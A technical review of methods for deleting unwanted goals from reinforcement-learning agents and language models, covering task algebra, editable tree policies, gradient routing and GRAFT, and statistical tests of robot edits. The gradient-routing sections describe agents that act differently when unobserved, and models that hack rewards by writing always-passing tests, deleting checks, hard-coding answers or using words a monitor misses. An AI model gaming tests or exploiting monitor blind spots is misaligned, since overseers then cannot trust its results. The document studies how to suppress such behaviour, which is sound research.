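Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, let an operator combine tasks with "and", "or" and "not". Their agent learns a separate value for each place where a run can end, so it knows how to reach all of them, including those it does not currently want. They write this extended value as $\bar Q(s,g,a)$, where $g$ is the end state the agent is heading for. The negation of a task $M$ is

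$$\bar Q_{\neg M}=\big(\bar Q_{\mathcal U}+\bar Q_{\varnothing}\big)-\bar Q_M,$$

where $\mathcal U$ is the task in which every ending is desirable and $\varnothing$ the task in which none is. "Or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller.

The formula gives the best policy for the negated task without further learning if all tasks share the same states and actions, each action has a fixed result, and the tasks differ only in their rewards for ending a run. The full rules of logic hold only if each ending also earns one of two rewards.

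Suppose a run can end at the cheese, the corner or a door. A desired ending earns 1 and any other earns 0, and walking there costs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. The best values from the starting square are:

| Task | Cheese | Corner | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything desired ($\mathcal U$) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Nothing desired ($\varnothing$) | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Cheese | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
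| Not cheese | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Cheese or corner | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| (Cheese or corner) and not cheese | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

When an operator negates "cheese", the mouse goes to the door, although nobody asked it to. To delete cheese from the goal "cheese or corner", the operator has to use the expression in the last row, which leaves only the corner.

Negation also makes the agent avoid the cheese, whereas a zero weight usually makes it indifferent. If eating the cheese does not end the run, the mouse might have two routes to the corner. The shorter one crosses the cheese and has successor features (0.8, 0.7), and the longer one goes round it and has (0, 0.6). With $w=(0,1)$, the mouse takes the shorter route. With $w=(-1,1)$, the routes are worth −0.1 and 0.6, so it takes the longer one. In the Boolean design, the agent learns its route to each ending under the largest possible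 penalty for ending anywhere else, so if touching the cheese ends the run, it will go round the cheese to reach the corner.

The environment's rules also matter. In the grid world that Nangue Tasse and colleagues used, a run ends only when the agent chooses to stay on a goal square, so it can walk across an unwanted goal without penalty. In the original maze game, reaching the cheese ends the run, so a mouse that wanted the corner would avoid the cheese even if it gave cheese zero weight.

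Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show that this design can be simpler. Every entry in the table comes from one of the top two rows, and they prove that this always holds when actions have fixed results and endings earn one of two rewards. An agent therefore needs only those two value functions and a list of desired endings, and deleting a goal means removing it from the list. The original scheme would have the agent learn 12 value functions for 1,000 possible endings. Learning more than two brought no improvement in their experiments, which included image-based and continuous-control tasks.

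Their result breaks down when actions have uncertain outcomes. On a slippery floor, for example, the best route to the corner may depend on whether ending at the cheese by accident is acceptable. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a worst-case counterexample in which each set of desired endings can need its own best policy, so ten endings could require up to 1,024 policies. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that their compositions stayed optimal or very close to it in tests with uncertain outcomes. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the algebra suits tasks of reaching a place by the shortest path, so an instruction such as "never pass the stove" doesn't fit it directly.

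### Policies written in named concepts

Other designs keep the policy readable and let people edit what it takes into account. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces agents called SCoBots, which choose actions in three stages. An object detector lists the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties. Fixed formulas then compute relations such as distance and speed. Finally, a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, picks the action. The researchers first train a small neural network for this last stage, then convert it into the tree.

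In the video game Pong, the team used the tree to find a problem that they say nobody had noticed before. The agent should move its paddle to meet the ball, but it mostly compared its paddle's height with the opponent's. The game makes the opponent follow the ball, so the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation of 99.6%. When the team made the opponent invisible, both this agent and ordinary neural networks fell to the level of random play. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the ordinary networks had not exposed the problem because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

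Delfosse and colleagues then deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, so this was not a run-time edit. The average score in ordinary Pong, on a scale from −21 to 21, was 17.2 before guidance and 17.5 after it. The new agent could also play against an invisible opponent. They had also removed other concepts, such as colour, so the two scores don't isolate the effect of deleting the opponent. Pruning can also remove something useful. In Boxing, the guided agent scored 69.0 and the unguided one scored 97.1.

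Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the same fault without retraining. Their method, INTERPRETER, copies a trained network into a short program:

1. Run the current policy in the game, record the situations it meets, and ask the original network what it would do in each.
2. Fit a decision tree to those answers. Each test uses one quantity, such as the ball's height, or the difference between two.
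3. Repeat with situations from the new tree, and keep the tree that plays best.
4. Turn the tree into a Python program of if-else statements.

One of the Pong program's six tests used the opponent's height, which Kohler and colleagues replaced with the ball's height. The program then played about as well as before in the ordinary game and no longer did worse when the opponent stood still after returning the ball. They also added a goal in Seaquest, a submarine game that gives no points for rescuing divers. One new line at the top of the program made the submarine rise when it had a diver, and it then rescued at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. Because that line overrides everything below it, an engineer would need to check that the submarine still does its other tasks.

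*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) translates a network into logical rules and back. The network's layers approximate "and" and "or". After training, the researchers remove unnecessary connections and round the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, so that each unit becomes an exact rule. They can edit the rules and convert them back into weights.

In the test, an agent had to open three doors in a corridor and step onto a goal square. One variation required it to operate the goal from the square in front, and another required it to stand on the goal and operate it there. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at both variations. With edited rules, the agent finished both in the fewest possible steps without retraining. The edits replaced one way of finishing with another, so they show that rules can redirect an agent, but not whether deleting one goal leaves others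 intact.

Converting the network into rules can itself reduce performance. Rounding gives equal weight to conditions that the network had weighted differently, and in one run two actions became correct at the same time. In Blackjack, the share of games won fell from 42.2% to 40.8% after conversion. Engineers should therefore compare the original network with the unedited rules before judging the effect of an edit.

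### Recombining policies while the agent runs

An operator could also keep a separate policy for each goal and leave out the unwanted one. Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia (2026), in *LEVER*, studied how well stored policies combine without new training or new experience. Their library held policies for reaching an exit, collecting gold, avoiding hazards and pulling a lever in small grid worlds. LEVER takes a written description of a task, finds relevant policies and adds their action values:

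$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a).$$

Setting a goal's weight to zero would delete that goal, but Vitenko and colleagues tested only building combined tasks, with every weight set to 1.

When only the immediate reward counted ($\gamma=0$), the combined policies earned about as much as policies trained from scratch, and sometimes more, in much less time. These grid worlds reward progress at every step, which probably explains why an agent could do well without looking ahead. With $\gamma=0.99$, performance was worse and less reliable.

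The sum fails over longer periods because each $Q_i$ is calculated as if the agent will pursue only goal $i$ from then on. Suppose going up leads to a fork with gold on one side and the exit on the other, and the agent can reach only one of them. Going up is worth 0.9 under both the gold policy and the exit policy. Going right leads to the gold and then the exit, and is worth 0.8 under each policy. The sum is 1.8 for up and 1.6 for right, so the agent goes up and gets 0.9, when it could have had 1.6. This error disappears if a deletion leaves only one goal, but it can remain if two or more are left.

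For neural networks, Vitenko and colleagues instead followed whichever policy gave the highest value, as in generalized policy improvement. But each policy's value is for its own old reward, not the new combination, so Barreto and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply. These combinations were competitive with training from scratch but consistently did worse than the best policy already in the library, partly because LEVER ranked the candidates imperfectly.

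LEVER is also limited by its library's coverage. In the grid worlds, it could combine values only for moves that appeared in the records of every selected policy, and it could not discover a missing route. A policy that always went for the gold may never have tried the path an agent needs once the gold no longer matters. Searching more combinations helped somewhat, but trying all of them often took longer than training a new policy.

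### Small worlds and unnamed goals

One objection to all these designs is that they need a small world or a good description of it. Delfosse and colleagues took object positions almost directly from the game's memory. When they simulated a worse detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, neural versions of their agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. The design can therefore tolerate some perception errors, but missing concepts are harder to overcome. Its list of objects can't describe the walls of a maze, so in its current form it would not suit even the cheese-seeking mouse.

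Readable policies also perform worse on some tasks. INTERPRETER's programs matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games but could not control two simulated legged robots. INTERPRETER can copy an existing agent if someone can describe the agent's observations in named quantities, whereas most of the other designs have to be in place before training.

The more serious objection is that an agent can still pursue a goal after the concept that names it is deleted. Delfosse and colleagues' experiments with SCoBots provide some evidence of this. When they removed relations such as distance, the agents that chose actions with a neural network did noticeably worse in only one of nine games, because a network can compute a distance from two positions, while the agents that used decision trees did worse in six. Deleting a concept therefore removes the information only if the agent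 can't work it out from what remains. For example, removing "end of the level" from a CoinRun agent would achieve little if the agent still knew its horizontal position.

Names can also be unclear or wrong. In Baugh and colleagues' corridor, a trained encoder supplied the conditions in the rules, with labels such as "a_5", and the researchers had to work out what each one meant. With successor features, the predictions could be wrong. If the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, a network that predicts the cheese entry of $\psi$ might learn to predict cheese in that corner whether or not any is there. If the operator then set the corner weight to zero, the mouse would still go to the corner because of the weight on cheese.

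Nobody seems to have tested this in an agent with successor features, but the same confusion caused goal misgeneralization in the original mouse. A readable design makes such a fault easier to find, as the Pong agent shows, but only if the fault appears in the readable part. Designers who can't name every cue in advance may prefer to direct training so that the unwanted goal forms in a part they can remove.

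## Training an unwanted goal into a removable part

Gradient routing is a training method that makes an unwanted goal form in one part of a network, which an operator can later remove. The designer doesn't have to write the goal down as an explicit term, but must recognise at least some examples of the unwanted behaviour during training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and tried it on a small gridworld agent. In October 2026, another team used it against reward hacking in language models.

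### Which weights each example changes

Training normally has two passes. In the forward pass, the network computes an output. In the backward pass, the training program works out how each weight affected the error and adjusts all of them. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and blocks some of the adjustments:

1. Add a removable part $F$ to the network, beside the part $R$ that will stay.
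2. Run each training example through both parts and compute the error as usual.
3. If a label or an automatic monitor flags the example as unwanted behaviour, adjust only $F$. Otherwise adjust both parts.
4. After training, delete $F$ or set its output to zero.

With $m(x)=1$ for a flagged example and 0 for any other, the changes to the weights $\theta_R$ and $\theta_F$ are

$$\Delta\theta_R=-\eta\,\big(1-m(x)\big)\nabla_{\theta_R}L(x),\qquad \Delta\theta_F=-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_F}L(x),$$

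where $L$ is the error and $\eta$ the step size. Later versions add examples that the designer trusts to be free of the unwanted behaviour. The network runs on these with $F$ switched off, so that $R$ learns to work alone.

| Training example | Kept part $R$ | Removable part $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unwanted | No change | Changes |
| Not flagged | Changes | Changes |
| Trusted, with $F$ switched off | Changes | No change |

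A flag determines which part of the network learns a behaviour. The agent gets the same reward whether or not the behaviour is flagged, so training does not favour versions of it that the monitor misses.

### Absorption

A designer who can flag every bad example can simply discard them all. If the flags miss some, discarding the rest still lets the missed examples teach the behaviour to the whole network. With gradient routing, much of what the missed examples teach also ends up in $F$, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

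Suppose a network's tendency to cheat is the sum of one weight in $R$ and one in $F$. Both start at 0, and training pushes the sum towards 1. A flagged example raises only the weight in $F$, while an unflagged one raises both by the same amount. If half the examples are flagged, $F$ rises twice as fast as $R$, and training stops with $F$ at 0.67 and $R$ at 0.33. Removing $F$ leaves a tendency of 0.33. If the designer had discarded the flagged examples instead, training on the rest would still have raised the tendency to 1.

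A real network may separate the two parts better than this, because the update to each weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies. Once $F$ has a feature that is active whenever the agent cheats, even unflagged cheating should change $F$ more than $R$.

Cloud and colleagues saw signs of absorption in language models. In one model, they routed the word "California" to a single activation, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with it too. In another, they tried to remove the ability to predict children's stories about trees. When only some of these stories had labels, routing removed more of the ability than discarding the labelled stories did, although the model also got worse at predicting other stories. They also tested a design in which only one of two modules runs on each story. Removing the module for tree stories worked only when every tree story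 had a label. This fits the explanation, because a module that isn't running can't reduce the error on an example, so the module that is running has to learn the same ability.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much leaks into $R$. They trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled and routing the rest into a removable part. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled text contained 144 million tokens, so about 0.7% of it had leaked. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and larger models leaked less. But the unlabelled stories were chosen at random, whereas a real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of behaviour every time.

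### Diamond and Ghost

In Cloud and colleagues' gridworld, an agent moves on a 5 × 5 grid with one Diamond square and one Ghost square in random places. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square or has taken 32 steps. The designers want it to go only to Diamond, but they can't always tell where it went. Each square is under oversight with probability $p$. If the agent ends on a square without oversight, the training program detects only that it reached one of the two. The agent's observations show which squares are under oversight, so it can learn to behave differently when a square isn't.

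The policy has a Diamond module $E_D$, a Ghost module $E_G$ and a gate $\Gamma$, which outputs a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output}(s)=\Gamma(s)\,E_D(s)+\big(1-\Gamma(s)\big)\,E_G(s).$$

Reaching either square earned a reward of 1. When an episode ended at Diamond under oversight, the training program adjusted $E_D$ but not $E_G$, and it did the reverse for Ghost. It also trained the gate to select the matching module. In episodes without oversight, it adjusted everything. After training, the researchers removed the Ghost module by fixing the gate at 1.

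The routed agent was compared with agents trained in two simpler ways, at different oversight levels. One method discarded episodes whose outcome was unknown. The other kept every episode, with a penalty of 1 for reaching Ghost under oversight and a reward of 1 for reaching Diamond, or Ghost without oversight. The agent trained by the second method avoided Ghost under oversight, but went there when Ghost was unsupervised and closer than Diamond. The agent trained by discarding episodes did not learn the shortest route to Diamond when oversight was below 40%, however long it trained. The routed agent did fairly well with 1% oversight, and with 5% it matched the other two at about 30%.

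An idealised comparison agent was trained on a random tenth of episodes, with the outcome of each one known. It needed three to four times as much training to match an agent routed at 10% oversight, but eventually scored about 0.2 higher. The routed agent lost points because it had become indifferent to Ghost, while the task required avoiding it. It walked onto Ghost whenever Ghost lay on its shortest path to Diamond.

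The experiment shows that routing can work even when an agent can tell whether anyone is watching. However, the grid is tiny, and the designers knew in advance that there were exactly two goals and gave each its own module.

### Adapters on a frozen language model

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply the idea to language models that have already learned to read and write. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the model's weights and adds two small adapters to each layer, one to retain and one to forget. The adapters sit beside the layer's MLP, a block that processes each token separately:

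$$h_{\text{out}}=\text{MLP}(h)+g_R(h)+g_F(h).$$

In a model with eight billion weights, the two adapters together add about 0.7%.

During reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks with both adapters on, and a monitor checks each attempt. Training on an attempt normally updates both adapters, but if the monitor flags it, only the forget adapter is updated, by twice the usual amount. Without the doubling, flagged behaviour would receive only half as much reinforcement, so the monitor would act as a hidden penalty. The agent also practises with only the retain adapter on, in a separate "anchor" environment where it can't cheat.

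LoRA adapters correct an existing weight matrix $W$. With two full corrections, the layer would use $W+\Delta_1+\Delta_2$, and the error would depend only on their sum, so every unflagged attempt would adjust both in exactly the same way. This is probably why Ward, Hu and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated behaviour less well. GRAFT's adapters each compute their own intermediate activations, so they can learn different things.

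### Before and after removal

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game in which the agent combines given numbers, each used once, to reach a target. The agent submits both a solution and the code that tests it, and earns full reward if the solution passes that test. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, deleting the check that it used each number once, or changing the problem to an easier one. The monitor caught every test that always passes but none of the other two kinds of cheating. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 4.7% of attempts.

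With no intervention, the agent learned to cheat in most attempts, and two of three training runs collapsed. When the researchers penalised attempts flagged by a monitor, the agent stopped writing tests that always pass but deleted the check in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought this agent was honest.

With GRAFT, while both adapters were on, the agent cheated by writing tests that always pass in up to 38% of its attempts. With the forget adapter removed, it cheated in 1.6%. It had also improved on a version of the game where cheating is impossible, by roughly 16 percentage points over the starting model according to the paper's main text, or by 19 points (from 60.2% to 79.2%) according to an appendix table.

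The researchers also tested the agent on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, which they had altered so that it could cheat on these too.

| | Starting model | Both adapters on | Forget adapter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, cheated | 1.4% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| HumanEval, problems solved | 60.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| LeetCode, cheated | 11.5% | 39.6% | 9.9% |
| LeetCode, hidden tests passed | 28.7% | 27.2% | 31.3% |

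On LeetCode, the agent mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into its program, which isn't possible in the arithmetic game. Removing the forget adapter also eliminated the increase in cheating on LeetCode, so the adapter had learned something broader than the cheat the monitor flagged. The agent that had received penalties cheated in about 39% of LeetCode attempts. The improvement in honest performance is harder to credit to GRAFT, because its anchor environment consisted of LeetCode problems. A model trained on the anchor environment alone did better on both sets, though it improved only slightly at the arithmetic game.

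Two other methods induce cheating during training with something that is removed afterward. Inoculation prompting uses an instruction to cheat, and preventative steering adds a hacking vector to the model's activations. Both left more cheating than GRAFT in the main experiment, but inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT when only half of the prompts allowed cheating.

To test whether routing mattered, Ward, Hu and colleagues trained both adapters on every attempt and then removed one. The agent still cheated about 22% of the time, so removing half of the new weights isn't enough to explain GRAFT's result.

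They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained reward hacking, and labeled a random fifth of the hacking sessions. They then tested it on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told the model to find shortcuts. The GRAFT model never hacked, while the original model and a model trained only on honest sessions each hacked in about 30% of tasks. The GRAFT model solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained only on honest sessions. Without the prompt, most of the models hacked in fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the differences between them were unclear. They trained one model per method. They also note that a model that ignores an instruction to hack is disobeying its user.

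In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a method from that comparison that closely resembles GRAFT. They first train an adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait, then freeze it and leave it attached while a second adapter learns the task. They discard the first adapter before deployment. Because the first adapter already produces the trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. In one of their nine tests, a model trained on French text in cipher learned French without reliably learning the cipher. Their basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did, and the results were too uncertain to rank the methods firmly. Ward, Hu and colleagues report that GRAFT did better than this method in their coding test, which suggests that letting the removable part keep learning alongside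 the rest helps.

### When the monitor misses a whole class

The arithmetic game doesn't fully test whether routing can remove cheats that the monitor misses, because those cheats never became common during GRAFT training. The agent was already earning full reward with tests that always pass, so it had little to gain from another cheat. Ward, Hu and colleagues call this preempting exploration.

Six toy environments with a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, provide a harder test. In one, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is. It earns 1 for the right answer and, on questions about colour, an extra 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor catches every word except "indeed". After training with penalties, the model consistently said "indeed". Across the six environments, penalising or discarding flagged answers left almost only the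 kinds of cheating that the monitor missed. GRAFT reduced both the caught and the missed kinds more than any other method, even though in some environments the model kept using the missed kinds throughout training while both adapters were on.

Two effects could explain this. The forget adapter may already make the missed cheats likely, so they cause smaller adjustments everywhere, or the adapter may take a larger share of each adjustment. Cloud and colleagues' account of absorption covers both effects, while Ward, Hu and colleagues use the word only for the second. Shilov and colleagues had found that unlabelled Spanish text changed the removable weights most, relative to their size. Ward, Hu and colleagues found no strong version of this pattern in the toy environments, so they consider their evidence for the second effect weak.

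GRAFT can also fail when the monitor's blind spot changes. In a toy addition environment, the monitor originally caught "indeed" and missed the other three words. When the researchers swapped the two groups, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. The proportion of cheating the monitor catches at the start can't fully explain this, because GRAFT still worked in the banana environment, where the monitor caught only about a fifth of the initial cheating. The proportion it catches as training continues probably matters more. The researchers had set up the original environments so that, without intervention, the model would learn to cheat often in ways the monitor could catch. They did not tune the blind spots to favour GRAFT, but the main results still come from conditions that suit it.

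Random misses by the monitor do less harm. Even when it flagged only one in ten of the cheats it could recognise, GRAFT often greatly reduced cheating. GRAFT led to less cheating than penalties did at every detection rate tested, but the model often did worse at its actual task.

### Skills that both behaviours need

Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as finding the shortest path to Ghost, from a disposition, the tendency to take it. Defending a computer system and breaking into one need many of the same capabilities, so removing them to prevent attacks would also make an agent worse at defense. Removing only the disposition avoids this problem, but the rest of the network then has to choose actions in situations that the removed part used to handle, and it may never have learned to do so.

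GRAFT cannot ensure that it routes only a disposition to the forget adapter. Unflagged attempts train both adapters, so the forget adapter also learns useful skills. In four altered versions of the programming problems, having both adapters on barely changed the cheating rate, but removing the forget adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points.

Sometimes the unwanted behaviour prevents the wanted one from developing. In a toy sorting environment, the model could earn reward on some prompts by copying a list instead of sorting it. When the researchers made these prompts hard to identify, the model copied every list, so the retain adapter had no examples of sorting to learn from. Penalties did slightly better because they changed what the model did during training.

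Routing can still be more selective than discarding data. Shilov and colleagues used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Their model did worse at biology than a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment, but better at the other three subjects. Routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%. The experiment dealt with knowledge in text, and the topic of a text is easier to label than the reasons for an agent's actions.

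### Goals that nobody flagged

If nobody foresees a goal, nobody can flag it, so both the removable part and the rest of the model learn it. The result would probably be similar to that of the model whose adapter was trained without routing, which cheated in 22% of attempts after the adapter was removed. Flags for a related behaviour may help, as with the LeetCode cheats, but an unforeseen goal may not be related to any flagged behaviour.

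This method is especially hard to apply to goal misgeneralization, because a monitor watching the mouse's movements during training would have detected nothing wrong. To flag the corner goal, the designers would have needed mazes where the two goals lead to different places. In CoinRun, including a small share of levels that separated the two goals greatly reduced the failure without any routing. Routing is therefore better suited to unwanted behaviour that the reward function itself reinforces, such as cheating on tests.

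GRAFT also does not remove any goal that the frozen model already had. Removing the forget adapter brought cheating on the two sets of programming problems back down to about the starting model's level, but no lower. Reducing it further requires another method, such as steering the model's activations while it runs.

### Why removal needs no retraining

Removing the part takes no gradient steps because training has already separated it from the rest of the model and, in the later versions, has also taught the rest to work alone. Cloud and colleagues' early language models were not trained to work without the removed part. When the researchers removed the virology neurons from a model with 0.7 billion weights, its error rose even more on ordinary web text than on virology, and they had to train it for another 32 steps. GRAFT worked about as well without its anchor environment as with it in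 the arithmetic game, but without it, task performance fell almost to zero in two of the six toy environments.

For the same reason, the method can't help with an agent that has already learned the goal in the ordinary way. Nobody could detach the corner goal from the original mouse, because no removable part holds it. The designer has to add the part before the training stage in which the goal forms, though with GRAFT that stage can come late.

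One training run can produce several versions of a model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) added separate modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, so that an operator can switch on only the ones a given user is allowed to access. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a module closely matched the effect of training without that subject's data. Training a separate model for each of the paper's five combinations of modules would have required five times as much training.

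Deleting the part is also more durable than editing activations. Shilov and colleagues' model needed retraining on 92 million tokens of biology to recover fully, compared with 13 million for a model that had unlearned biology after training. Roland and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning would partly restore a removed ability even in a model that had never seen the data. An operator who publishes the weights should delete the part from the file, since anyone could switch a disabled module back on.

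## Testing whether the goal is gone and the rest still works

Whatever method an engineer uses to remove a goal, the first sign of success is that the agent stops reaching it. The same result occurs if the edit has broken the agent, the test gave it no good opportunity to reach the goal, or there were too few rollouts to catch an occasional relapse. To rule these out, the engineer has to test the target goal and every retained task in complete runs.

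### The order of the test

1. Run the unedited agent on the target goal and on every retained task, and record how often it succeeds.
2. Decide what will count as suppression and how much loss on the retained tasks is acceptable.
3. Try several strengths of the edit on one set of starting states, and choose one by looking at the target and the retained tasks together.
4. Leave the edit alone from then on, and run the target and every retained task from a second set of starting states.

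The first step matters because an edit can't visibly suppress a goal that the agent rarely achieved anyway. OpenVLA completed one of its tasks in only 10% of rollouts. A policy with that success rate would fail 20 rollouts in a row about 12% of the time without any edit.

The second set of starting states guards against choosing a strength because of a lucky result. Suppose an edited robot still does the forbidden task in 10% of rollouts at each of five strengths. An engineer who runs 20 rollouts at each strength has nearly an even chance of finding at least one where the robot never does the task, and would naturally choose that strength.

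Tests on real robots need further precautions. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) summarises the usual ones: the team writes down its success criteria beforehand, someone who didn't write the criteria scores the rollouts, and the operator alternates between policies without knowing which one is running.

### Five targets at zero

Wang and colleagues could remove five skills from MergeVLA by subtracting a task vector while keeping a reasonable share of the other skills. For these five, they followed roughly this procedure, choosing the strength of each subtraction on 20 starting states and testing the edit on 20 different ones.

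| Skill subtracted | Strength | Target | Mean retention, other nine tasks | Success on worst retained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 0/20 | 78% | 35% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 1 | 0/20 | 65% | 0% |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 1 | 0/20 | 48% | 0% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 1 | 0/20 | 65% | 0% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 0/20 | 4% | 0% |

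Judged by the target column alone, all five edits worked perfectly. The average retention of 52% gives a better idea of the damage, but one edit keeps 78% and another only 4%. Even the average for a single edit is not enough to show that a particular task still works. Subtracting the wine-bottle vector left 65% of the robot's success on other tasks, yet at least one of those tasks stopped working completely, which matters to an operator who needs it.

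The cream-cheese result shows that choosing a strength based only on the target task can lead to a bad choice. At a strength of 1, the robot still did the forbidden task in 3 of 20 rollouts and kept 64% of its success on the other tasks. Wang and colleagues chose 1.25 because it brought success on the forbidden task to zero, without first measuring the other tasks at that strength. At 1.25, the robot lost nearly all of its ability to do those other tasks.

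Even the best edit, for the middle drawer, had a mean retention of 78% but cut success on two tasks by at least half. The robot put the wine bottle on the rack in 8 rollouts, down from 19, and the cream cheese in the bowl in 9, down from 18. It put the bowl on the plate in 20 rollouts, up from 18, and this 111% retention slightly raises the mean. Such gains are usually noise, so it is safer to cap each ratio at 100% before averaging.

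The lowest of nine noisy scores also tends to be lower than the true rate. If a robot had a 95% success rate on each of the nine tasks, there would be about an even chance that it scored 17 or fewer out of 20 (85%) on at least one. A worst score of 85%, which the unedited policy had, is therefore unremarkable. Scores of 35% and 0% are far too low for this noise to explain.

### Why small errors on demonstrations can mislead

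An engineer could check an edit without running the robot by computing the edited policy's next action at each step of recorded demonstrations and measuring how far it is from the demonstrator's action. This would be much easier than running the robot, but the one-step error doesn't capture how the robot's own mistakes build up during a run, a problem that *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls compounding errors.

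A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the policy adds an error $\varepsilon$ at every step, and any deviation the robot already has is multiplied by a factor $a$ before the next one. Starting from no deviation,

$$e_{t+1}=a\,e_t+\varepsilon,\qquad e_T=\varepsilon\,\frac{a^T-1}{a-1}.$$

If $a=0.9$, the robot tends to correct itself, and after 100 steps it is off by about $10\varepsilon$. If $a=1.05$, it is off by about $2{,}600\varepsilon$, even though the one-step error is the same. An edit can therefore ruin a task by making the robot slightly worse at correcting itself, while leaving the one-step error almost unchanged. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially in this way even when the physical system is stable and the demonstrator keeps it stable.

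In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the edit with the lower one-step loss did more damage to the robot's ability to put a wine bottle on a cabinet. They edited MergeVLA's image-and-text weights in two ways. Subtracting the middle-drawer vector raised the loss by 0.09, and the robot still completed the wine-bottle task in 90% of rollouts. Adding that vector together with the one for putting the bowl on the stove raised the loss by only 0.05, but the robot never completed the task.

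*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared policies' errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 real rollouts. The policies, which were of four types, controlled a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Within each type, policies with smaller errors succeeded more often, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would do better.

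The policy with the smallest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. In 96% of its rollouts the arm never left its resting position, a failure that can't be detected from demonstrations because the arm moves in all of them. Errors are not fully comparable across types of policy, since Cowling scored some over longer stretches of future actions than others. But two policies scored over the same 50 steps had almost equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, while their success rates were 38% and 73%. Nearly all of that difference came from rollouts in which the first policy's arm never started moving.

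A robot that never starts would also score zero on the target goal, so an engineer should count such rollouts separately. The error on demonstrations is still useful for discarding obviously broken edits. For SmolVLA, this error predicted success well in the rollouts where the arm moved. *VLA-Forget* (2026), which removes robot behaviour by further training, sensibly reports offline measures of forgetting and retained accuracy together with closed-loop success.

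### What zero out of twenty shows

An agent that achieves the target in 0 of 20 rollouts may still achieve it sometimes. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with $x$ successes in $n$ independent rollouts. With 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad \hat p=\frac{x}{n},\quad z=1.96.$$

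With no successes, $\hat p=0$ and the upper limit simplifies to

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{3.84}{n+3.84}.$$

| Rollouts, none successful | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 50 | 7% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 200 | 2% |
| 380 | 1% |

A robot that never does the forbidden task in 20 rollouts could still do it about once in six attempts. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 380 rollouts with no occurrences. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends Wilson or exact intervals for rates near 0 or 1. The usual formula, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives an interval of zero width whenever the robot never does the task, however few rollouts were run.

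Retained tasks also need many rollouts, because the engineer has to show that any loss is small. According to *RoboLab* (2026), 10 rollouts of a task give a margin of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and 100 rollouts give about 10 points. After the middle-drawer edit, the robot put the bowl in the top drawer in 7 of 20 rollouts (Wilson interval 18% to 57%). The unedited policy succeeded in 17, so the edit clearly did damage, but 20 rollouts are too few to show how much, or to detect a fall from 95% to 90%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 rollouts per task on hardware and 200 in simulation.

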